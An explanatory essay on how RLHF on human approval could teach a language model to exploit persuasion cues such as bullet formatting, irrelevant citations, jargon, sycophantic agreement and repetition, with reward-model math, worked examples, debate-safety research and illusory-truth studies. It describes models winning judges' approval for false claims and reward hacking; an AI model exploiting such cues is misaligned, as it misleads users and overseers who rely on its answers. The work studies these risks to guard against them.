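# Which persuasion effects would a language model trained on human approval learn to exploit?

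## What does it mean for a model to be trained on a judge's approval?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judges read a language model's answers and say which they prefer, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers adopted the method for goals that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Judges respond to whether an answer is true, but its length, layout and confident tone can also sway them. Psychologists have documented many such influences, and rewarding judges' approval could teach a model to use any of them.

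LMArena is a public website that shows people answers from two anonymous chatbots and asks them to vote for one. One visitor asked for the top five companies to work for. The first answer was a long list of bullet points that put Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple in the top five of the 2022 Fortune, Glassdoor and LinkedIn lists, and added salary figures. None of it was true. The second answer, in plain prose, named companies that do top those lists and warned that the order changes from year to year. A reader who didn't already know the lists couldn't tell from the screen which answer was right, and the visitor voted for the bullet points. Surge AI, which published the case, sells labelled data and runs a competing leaderboard, so it had a commercial reason to pick an example that made LMArena look bad. Its explanation that the formatting won the vote is a guess about one person's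 motives.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a section of the same site for chatbots that search the web. In their paper, *Search Arena* (2025), three experts re-judged 100 votes and agreed with 68% of them, excluding ties; chance agreement would be 50%. But a reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove that a vote was wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested annotators on comparisons with a known right verdict, made by planting one to three mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, in one of two long factual answers. Annotators who expressed a preference chose the answer with the planted mistakes 23% of the time.

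LMArena tells visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained", though the influence can be indirect. Lambert notes that some companies train on their users' votes while others use them only to compare models, and that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular chatbots. Whoever the judge is, each training record contains a question, two answers and a label showing which answer won. In the vote described above, the winning answer included invented rankings, so training on that record would reward them along with the rest of the answer.

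### From a vote to a trained model

Lambert describes three steps. First, a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. This model, not yet trained on approval, is the base model. The developer then collects comparisons between answers and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the base model so that its answers score higher.

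A judge's weaknesses get in at the second step. Annotators often mark their choice on a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser. The winner need only beat its rival, and both can be wrong. To turn these results into scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to question x, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

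$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a judge prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first response leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how judges' preference for a layout affects the score. Suppose that judges comparing two equally accurate answers choose the bulleted one 60% of the time. The formula converts this into a bonus of 0.41 for bullets. Suppose also that, when the layout is the same, they choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, which gives accuracy a bonus of 0.85. A wrong answer with bullets then scores 0.44 less than a right answer without them, and wins 39% of the time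 instead of the 30% it would win if neither had bullets. On a question where the judges can't tell right from wrong, accuracy adds nothing to the score, so the wrong answer with bullets wins 60% of the time.

The formula has no term for truth. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conclude in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when a reward model learns from preferences, a systematic bias in its scores reflects a bias in the people who supplied those preferences.

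For the third step, Shapira and colleagues write the usual training goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the model in training, represented by the probability it gives each possible answer y. The first term is its average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its answers have drifted from the base model's. Developers penalize this drift because the score only approximates what they want, and maximizing it without restraint produces bad answers. The number β sets the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for drift. Best-of-N selection gives a similar result without further training. The developer draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so N sets the optimization pressure as β does in training.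 With either method, a feature becomes more common if answers that contain it tend to outscore the base model's other answers. How fast it spreads depends on the size of that advantage and on how often the base model already used it.

Developers now combine RLHF with other methods at this stage of training. For tasks such as mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the judge. AI systems also supply some of the preference judgments, and Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the mix for the latest models. Human approval should therefore matter most on questions with no automatic check, where a judge's mistakes are also hardest to notice.

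### Four things to reward

A *trained arguer* is a language model whose training rewards it for winning a judge's approval or changing a judge's beliefs. Four quantities can serve as that reward.

| What earns the reward | What the judge does | What can stop a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Picks the better of two answers | The contrast with a truer answer |
| Approval as correct | Says whether a single answer is right | The judge's own knowledge or checking |
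| Winning a debate | Picks between two arguers defending opposite answers | An opponent who points out the error |
| Change of belief | Reports a belief before and after reading | The judge's resistance to a bad argument |

The same trick can raise a model's score a lot under one of these rewards and not at all under another. If both answers in a pair use bullet points, neither gains an advantage from them, but a judge who sees only one answer may still rate it higher for its bullets. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a person's mistaken belief, can win preference and approval, but it gains nothing under a change-of-belief reward because the belief stays the same. A defect of that reward is that the model scores by moving the judge toward whichever side it has to argue, so truth helps only to the extent that false claims are harder to make convincing.

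Debate looks like the safest of the four because it supplies a critic, but Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that its safety depends on how well people judge. Two AI systems defend rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify both the judge's abilities and the judge's biases. A judge who can follow an argument they couldn't have invented might reach conclusions beyond their own powers, but one who welcomes evidence for what they already believe would reward the arguer for supplying more. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, and said it was unclear which side people fall on.

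Irving and Askell concluded that AI safety needed experiments on judges, and that these could begin before AI improved. Models in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters. The experiments should test whether the *winning* strategy is honest, because debaters picked at random might lose when they lie only because they haven't practiced lying. A useful test would also need questions with a known answer, plausible falsehoods, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts that the judge can check. In one of their own informal trials, on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present for the whole debate picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Models now debate fluently, so people no longer need to stand in for them, but this doesn't settle how good the judges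 are.

### When persuasion is exploitation

An arguer that learns to persuade hasn't necessarily learned anything bad, since good arguments persuade too. The problem arises when what it learns raises approval of false claims as well as true ones. A *cue* is a feature of an argument that can move a judge without being evidence for the claim. An arguer exploits a cue when it uses the cue because it wins approval, including when the claim is false. Exploiting a cue doesn't require an intention to deceive. Irving and Askell observe that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

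Some citations give evidence to a reader who opens them, and others are only decoration. Miroyan and colleagues classified each citation in about 800 conversations by whether the linked page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. They then added these counts to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning votes. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while contradicting ones had no significant effect. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits.

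Other judges were less easily swayed by citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its platform for questions about the scientific literature clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers favoured fewer citations from more varied sources, and marked down answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. Whether a model can exploit a cue therefore depends on who is judging.

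A cleaner test attaches the same cue to both true and false claims. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They had a model rewrite one side's arguments, adding jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case. The altered side was right in half the rewritten debates. Taken together, the rewrites helped whichever side had them. If they had helped only the accuser of the real culprit, they would have been working as evidence.

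### How large is an effect?

Researchers report such results on several scales. Suppose one group of judges reads an argument in plain words, another reads it with added jargon, and both rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The plain version averages 50 and the jargon version 54, so the jargon raised average agreement by 4 points. If the ratings within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, the standardised effect size d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The related measure g adds a correction for small samples.

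Suppose the same judges vote instead, each siding with the argument if their agreement passes 50. If their ratings are bell-shaped, the "small" effect raises the share who side with it from 50% to 58%, a gain of 8 percentage points, or about one judge in twelve. The same d would add only 3 points if 90% of the judges had already sided with the argument, so cues change more verdicts when judges are closely divided.

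Liu and colleagues found a shift of 8.6 percentage points in the share of judges choosing the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They kept only altered debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so the figure describes cases where the cues were more effective. The citation coefficients are on a different scale, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 0.27 turns an even vote into 57%.

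### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

Two theories of persuasion from the 1980s describe when people are swayed by cues rather than arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route, on which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they go by things like the speaker's standing or the number of points made. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the matter through. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes careful processing from rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". In this model, people can use both at once, and they keep thinking until they feel sure enough. When the evidence is ambiguous, a rule of thumb can also bias careful processing, so that someone impressed by the source interprets the arguments in the source's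 favour.

A paid, attentive judge who lacks expertise has the motivation but not the ability. Both models suggest that pay and attention will protect such a judge from errors that care alone can catch, such as a contradiction or a wrong sum, but should help much less with errors that take knowledge to spot. The judge still has to reach a verdict, so it will rest on cues. On Chaiken's account, the judge may not notice this, because relying on cues feels like weighing the arguments.

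The judges in the detective study roughly fit this description. They knew the case only from what the debaters told them. Liu and colleagues paid them $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit, and made them go through every turn of the debate in order, but the cues still influenced them.

Programmers who were free to check the answers also did poorly. In the user study for *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), twelve programmers compared answers by an early ChatGPT with human answers to programming questions. They could run code and search most of the web, and all of them tested some code. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, and seven of the twelve attributed this to ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations. They preferred the human answer in about two thirds of cases. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but ChatGPT had answered five of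 the eight questions wrongly, so choosing among its answers at random would give a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants who knew the topic better were not significantly less likely to miss an error, which does not fit the two models well, though with twelve people only a very large difference would have shown.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the findings above concern *susceptibility*, meaning that people respond to a cue. The detective study adds evidence of *instructed use*, since Liu and colleagues told a model which cues to include and those cues helped its side. Neither shows *emergence*, in which training on approval produces the cue without anyone asking for it. Shapira and colleagues offer an example of emergence in their comparison of an RLHF-trained model with its predecessor from before RLHF. The RLHF version agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often.

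People's susceptibility to a cue doesn't guarantee that the cue will emerge in a model trained on their approval. The cue may be so rare in the base model's answers that training seldom rewards it, or the model may first learn an easier way to win the same approval, such as writing longer answers. Showing that training on approval produced a cue also requires a comparison with the model before that training. A chatbot that writes in confident bullet points may have already picked up the habit from the example answers used to teach it to follow instructions.

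## How large must an effect be before training finds it?

A cue can spread through training even if its effect on judges is small. Shapira and colleagues worked out how far such a cue should spread in an idealised version of RLHF. They studied sycophancy, but most of their theorems hold for any feature of an answer.

### How training reweights answers

If training could strike a perfect balance between a high score and the penalty for drift, the resulting model would give each answer the probability

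$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this account training invents nothing. It only changes the odds among answers the base model might have given anyway. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, then at β = 2 the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Now let g be 1 for an answer that contains some cue and 0 for an answer that doesn't. The change in the cue's frequency (Theorem 1) is

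$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. In the second form, p is the cue's frequency in the base model's answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^{βr} of answers with and without the cue. So the cue becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it.

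The factor p(1−p) is zero when the base model never uses the cue, so such a cue can't spread, however much judges would like it. The factor applies to each question separately, so the cue's overall frequency can be misleading. A model that uses a cue in 10% of its answers might use it every time on a tenth of questions and never on the rest. The factor would then be zero on every question, because no question would have answers both with and without the cue to compare.

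At low pressure the condition is simpler, and the cue spreads if answers with it have the higher average score (Theorem 2). At high pressure the average can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives very high scores much more weight. Suppose half the base model's answers agree with a user's mistake and always score 1. The other half correct it, and one in twenty of these corrections scores 3 while the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 1 its frequency rises from 50% to 58%. At β = 2 it falls to 26%, because the few high-scoring corrections now carry most of the weight. In the same way, flattery that occasionally scores very high could spread even if its average score were lower.

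Best-of-N selection follows the same logic, with N·U^(N−1) as the weight (Theorem 3), where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N selects an answer if the other N−1 candidates all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). The selected answer can contain the cue only if at least one candidate does, so the cue's frequency can't exceed 1−(1−p)^N.

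Shapira and colleagues also traced the gap in scores to the judges. Only comparisons between an answer with the feature and one without it can create the gap. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the judges' choices, the average gap equals the feature's average log-odds of winning those comparisons, which can be negative even when the feature wins most of them. Suppose nine in ten uses of a feature win 60% of the time and the tenth is so grating that it wins 2% of the time. The feature wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so gentle training would make it rarer.

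### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt they sampled 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that supported the user scored higher on average than those that corrected the user.

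They then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement higher, and ran best-of-N on a different model's ordinary answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers, so this result partly follows from the method. It was not guaranteed, though, because answers one model wrote on instruction might have been a poor guide to what another model writes without such instructions.

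The agreeing answers may also have been warmer or less hedged than the corrections, and the experimenters didn't control for length or sentiment. That weakens a claim about sycophancy in particular, but it matters less for the wider question because a warm, unhedged tone is itself a cue. The theory is also limited because it assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which follows a shift in raters' preferences along the same path, adds that the actual change depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure.

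As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

This is just enough to hold agreement at the base model's level. They prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the base model, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They haven't tested the method in training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

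Penalizing one cue can also push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

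### A worked example

Suppose the base model uses a cue in 10% of its answers to each question, and judges who would otherwise split evenly choose the answer with the cue 58.6% of the time, matching the 8.6-point shift Liu and colleagues measured in debates. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the cue a bonus of δ = ln(0.586/0.414) ≈ 0.35. A weaker cue that wins 52% of the time has a bonus of 0.08.

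Suppose also that the cue adds the same bonus to every answer and is as common in good answers as in bad ones. Then m₁ is e^{βδ} times m₀, and training multiplies the odds of the cue by that factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\beta\delta}$$

The base model's odds are 1 to 9. For the stronger cue at β = 10, the factor is about 32, which raises the odds to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%.

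| Judges choosing the answer with the cue | Bonus δ | Frequency at β = 1 | Frequency at β = 10 | Informative comparisons needed | Total labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 0.35 | 14% | 78% | 260 | 1,500 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 11% | 20% | 4,900 | 27,000 |

At high pressure, the results depend heavily on the size of the effect. At β = 10, the two ends of the confidence interval around Liu and colleagues' estimate give final frequencies of 26% and 97%.

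Researchers have trained models with β = 10 and with higher values. Developers usually report the inverse of β, as a coefficient on the drift penalty. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 for one training method and started another at 0.01, which correspond to β = 10 and β = 100. But β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

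Real training also stops short of the ideal, so the 78% is better read as the point training pushes towards than as a forecast. Suppose the other differences between answers make their scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal model at β = 10 would then write answers that score, on average, ten standard deviations above the base model's mean, which the base model would in practice never produce. Under the same assumption, choosing the best of 16 answers raises the stronger cue only from 10% to about 17%.

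### How many labels does it take?

Before training can use a cue, the reward model has to learn the bonus from judges' labels. A comparison is informative only if exactly one of its two answers has the cue. When both answers are drawn independently from the base model, this is true of 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The label counts in the table assume independent verdicts and a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

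A reward model fits its best estimate to the labels it has, whether or not the effect is statistically significant, so it may learn the wrong thing when labels are scarce. With only 260 informative comparisons, the estimate for the weaker cue would have the wrong sign about one time in four, and training would then suppress a cue that judges like.

Large datasets mostly remove this problem. The datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined included about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and a merged collection of 700,000 comparisons with labels from several kinds of source. By the same calculation, datasets of those sizes could reveal shifts of about 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively, for a cue found in a tenth of answers. A consistent effect could therefore affect the reward even if it were much smaller than psychologists would normally consider worth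 studying.

A reward model learns even faster from consistent labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing a list from a training set, then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. Adding 0.14% of such pairs, on the order of a hundred, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Language models trained against reward models biased in this way used more lists and bold text, especially when the training method kept generating and scoring fresh answers. Human judges are never as unanimous as the planted labels, so the experiment shows how little data a reward model needs under ideal conditions.

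*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 real preference comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the worked example at β = 10, preferences of these sizes would raise a cue's frequency from 10% to about 99% for lists and 39% for jargon. But the structured answers may have been better answers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the cue.

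Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average across the five features, human judges slightly tended to choose the response with less of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score the response with more of it higher (+0.36). A reward model can therefore favor a cue more than the people it imitates do, so the cue's measured effect on people is not an upper limit on what training can gain from it.

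### When the cue is rare

If the base model used the stronger cue in one answer in a thousand instead of one in ten, ideal training at β = 10 would raise that share to only 3%. The reward model would also need about 130,000 labels to detect the cue's effect, because so few comparisons would be informative.

In real training, a model must also happen to produce a rare behaviour before that behaviour can be rewarded. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with very small language models that played text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed twice, a hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the models' original training data showed a player switching tools at the right moment. They then applied reinforcement learning, which compared several attempts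 at the same puzzle. A model could learn to switch from a group of attempts only if it switched and won in at least one of them.

The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. Runs with about 10 expected groups had a 10% chance of learning it, those with 35 had a 50% chance, and those with 80 had a 90% chance. When the original data showed the switch in 1 of every 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. But at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much training.

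The experiment also complicates the rule that training can't amplify what the base model never does. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from other obstacles. Shapira and colleagues' formula leaves out this transfer because it treats each question separately. A trained arguer might likewise learn on some topics that a confident tone wins, then use it on topics where the base model was always cautious.

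These models had at most 85 million parameters, an automatic check supplied the reward, and there was no penalty for drift, so the figure of 35 groups shouldn't carry over to human approval. But it is probably still true that whether a behaviour is too rare to learn depends on how much training the developer can run. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise separates rare behaviours that training can amplify from unsupported ones that need new information, tools or learning processes. Training can amplify most persuasion cues, rare or common, because they all appear in the large amounts of human argument a model is trained on.

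### When the effect varies from message to message

The worked example gives the cue the same bonus everywhere, which persuasion research suggests is unusual. Experimenters have compared messages that stress gains with messages that stress losses, stories with statistics, and one-sided arguments with two-sided ones. Across 30 such design choices, covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants, the median of the average effects is a correlation of 0.10. That equals a standardised effect size d of about 0.2, enough to shift an even split among judges to 58% in favour.

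Effects vary widely around the average. The typical 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall, runs from a correlation of −0.16 to one of 0.37. If judges were evenly divided beforehand, the same choice of style could leave anywhere from 37% to 79% of them on the writer's side. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval includes both positive and negative effects. Specifying the circumstances, such as the medium or the audience's involvement, hardly narrowed the intervals.

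This makes it hard for a human writer to rely on a single rule. Telling a story, for example, might help a little on average and still backfire perhaps one time in five. The writer seldom learns which messages backfired, because readers see only one version of each.

A model can learn to use a cue on some topics and avoid it on others. Suppose a cue raises the score by 0.35 on half of all topics and lowers it by 0.35 on the other half, so that its average effect is zero. Ideal training at β = 10 would raise the cue's frequency from 10% to 78% on the first half and cut it to 0.3% on the second. An experiment that reported only the average would show no effect, but the trained model would use the cue in 39% of its answers, nearly all of them on topics where it raises the score.

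But the reward model must be able to predict where the cue works. If fifty topics each needed a separate estimate, the 1,500 labels would become 75,000, though a reward model can need fewer by generalising between similar topics. Some of the variation may also depend on information that neither model has. The circumstances that persuasion researchers have tested so far explain little of it. *Persuasion Index* (2026) suggests that a model might be able to predict some of this variation, because features of the text predict which arguments persuade, and the useful features differ between topics and stances. But it also suggests that the effect of engaging language depends on the audience's prior attitudes and the setting, which can't be determined from the text.

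Adapting to individual judges looks less rewarding than adapting to topics. A standard reward model scores an answer the same way for every judge, so training can't tailor answers to a judge unless the prompt contains clues about that person. Even with such clues, the gains are often small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the effect of personalization did not exceed 1 percentage point in any study or with any method. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes mixed results, in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about the other person, but other large studies found little advantage over a strong generic prompt.

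Wide variation in an effect's size therefore hinders a trained arguer only where the variation is unpredictable. Because effects vary, a small average in the psychological literature is also weak evidence that training won't teach a model to use a cue.

### Four tests for each effect

Psychologists measured most persuasion effects in people who weren't judging arguments from a language model. An effect is a plausible target for training if it passes four tests.

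1. It moves verdicts in a task like the judge's. An effect on liking or trust earns nothing if judges then vote the same way. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

2. Text can deliver it under the rules. A written argument can sound certain, but it can't use a steady gaze or a deep voice. Word limits, a fixed layout or a ban on outside facts may remove other cues.

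3. The model already does it sometimes. The base model must produce the cue often enough for training to reward it, either on the question at hand or on others from which the habit can spread.

4. No opponent or randomisation cancels it. An opponent may use the same jargon or persuade the judge to discount it. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, an arguer can't learn to claim that position, though it can still learn what to say in whichever position it gets.

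## Do repetition and easy wording make a claim seem truer?

People tend to judge a sentence truer when it is easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. Clear print increases it, as does having seen or heard the sentence before.

Fluency, the ease of reading a claim, is a rough but real sign of truth, since a claim that fits what a reader already knows takes less effort to read. A reviewer of the largest meta-analysis on the subject wrote in its published *Peer Review File* that fluency goes along with all the main criteria people use for truth, including coherence and social consensus. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that people mostly choose friends and newspapers they trust, so a claim they have met before may well be more likely to be true than a new one.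 But people notice the ease more than its source, so an arguer who states a false claim three times can give it some of the ease of a true one.

People partly learn to link ease with truth, and they can learn the opposite. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which the easy-to-read statements were false and the faint ones true. After this training, participants judged repeated statements *less* likely to be true than new ones.

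### Statements people have met before

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The same people did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time and the rest not. All the statements were plausible but obscure. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial. People grew more certain that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

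In most later experiments, people first read a list of statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a longer list in which half the statements are new. The effect is the difference between the ratings of repeated and new statements. Some researchers instead compare a person's first and second ratings of the same statement.

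Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and found an average effect of 0.50 with the first measure and 0.39 with the second. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, point out a problem that makes these figures less reliable. 23 of the 51 studies gave no standard deviations, so the meta-analysis took them from other studies. It also included no formal test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis, but decided that the reporting was too poor for a valid one.

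Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, analysed 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They had to fill in missing numbers, including standard deviations for 136 of the effects. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is what publication bias would produce. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect of repetition on perceived truth at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing numbers, the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

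Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) also found that repetition makes statements seem truer, in a large experiment reported in *The Trajectory of Truth*. They had their plan reviewed before they collected any data, which kept the result safe from publication bias. The 567 people in their analysis rated the truth of repeated statements at an average of 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and new ones at 4.14. The difference appeared at every delay they tried, from no delay to a month, and shrank as the delay grew.

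The average effect is real but doesn't reliably predict the effect in any single case. The variation that Ye and colleagues report implies that a new experiment's true effect could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.3. Differences in method, such as the type of statement and the task participants did when they first read it, explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

### What would 0.37 mean for a vote?

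Suppose that the ratings of repeated and new statements follow two bell curves whose averages are 0.37 standard deviations apart. The probability that a randomly drawn repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn new one is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.37}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.60$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who always picked the higher-rated statement would pick the repeated one 60% of the time. In the worked example at β = 10, a cue with that advantage would spread from 10% of answers to nearly 90%.

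The 60% figure is too high, partly because researchers usually average each person's ratings over many statements before they calculate the spread. Single verdicts vary more than averages do, so the same difference in ratings would determine fewer of them.

The effect of repetition also seems to depend on contrast with new statements. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) found strong effects when people rated a mixture of repeated and new statements, but none when every statement was repeated. When two arguers both restate their main points, the judge sees something closer to the all-repeated list.

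Experimenters choose statements that hardly anyone can check from memory, so readers have little to judge by except how the statement feels. Repetition matters less when the content gives readers some clue about whether a statement is true. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (2023), whether a statement was actually true changed people's accuracy ratings about ten times as much as whether they had seen it before. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.17, less than half the figure for trivia. They suggest that researchers choose headlines less carefully for ambiguity, or that the look of a social media post makes readers more wary. The effect for opinions and similar claims was 0.47, but that estimate is based on only 12 effects.

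### Does knowing better help?

Knowing the facts protects people from this effect less than one would expect. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition made people more inclined to believe that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even though they knew it was the cheetah. One study found the effect even for the claim that the earth is a perfect square, but Ye and colleagues note that it doesn't appear reliably for extremely implausible statements.

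Repetition can also make claims seem truer to readers who are inclined to reject them. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accept climate science a set of claims, some in line with the science and some typical of climate sceptics. Fifteen minutes later the participants rated these claims and some new ones on a six-point scale. Sceptical claims they had already seen once scored 0.48 points higher than new sceptical claims in the first experiment and 0.63 points higher in the second. New claims in line with the science scored 0.70 and 0.85 points higher than new sceptical claims, so one earlier exposure made up about 70% of that gap.

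That is a striking result, but the participants first met the claims as "trivia statements", with no instruction to assess them.

### How many times?

Most experiments repeat a statement once or twice, but in Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements up to 27 times in one sitting. They rated how interesting each statement was every time it appeared. A week later, they rated how true these statements and new ones were on a six-point scale.

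| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points, and the other 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Differences beyond nine showings were not statistically significant. If arguments work the same way, an arguer would get most of the benefit of repetition by stating a claim twice.

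### When people judge truth from the start

Participants in these experiments usually had no reason to question whether a statement was true when they first read it. Bell and colleagues tested whether that matters. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about products with invented brand names, did about a minute of arithmetic, and then rated the truth of those and 60 new statements. They rated the repeated statements truer, even those that had carried a bright red "Advertising" label.

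In the second experiment, another 519 people did the same, except that they rated each statement's truth when they first read it. The gap between repeated and new statements shrank to roughly a tenth of its size in the first experiment and was no longer statistically significant.

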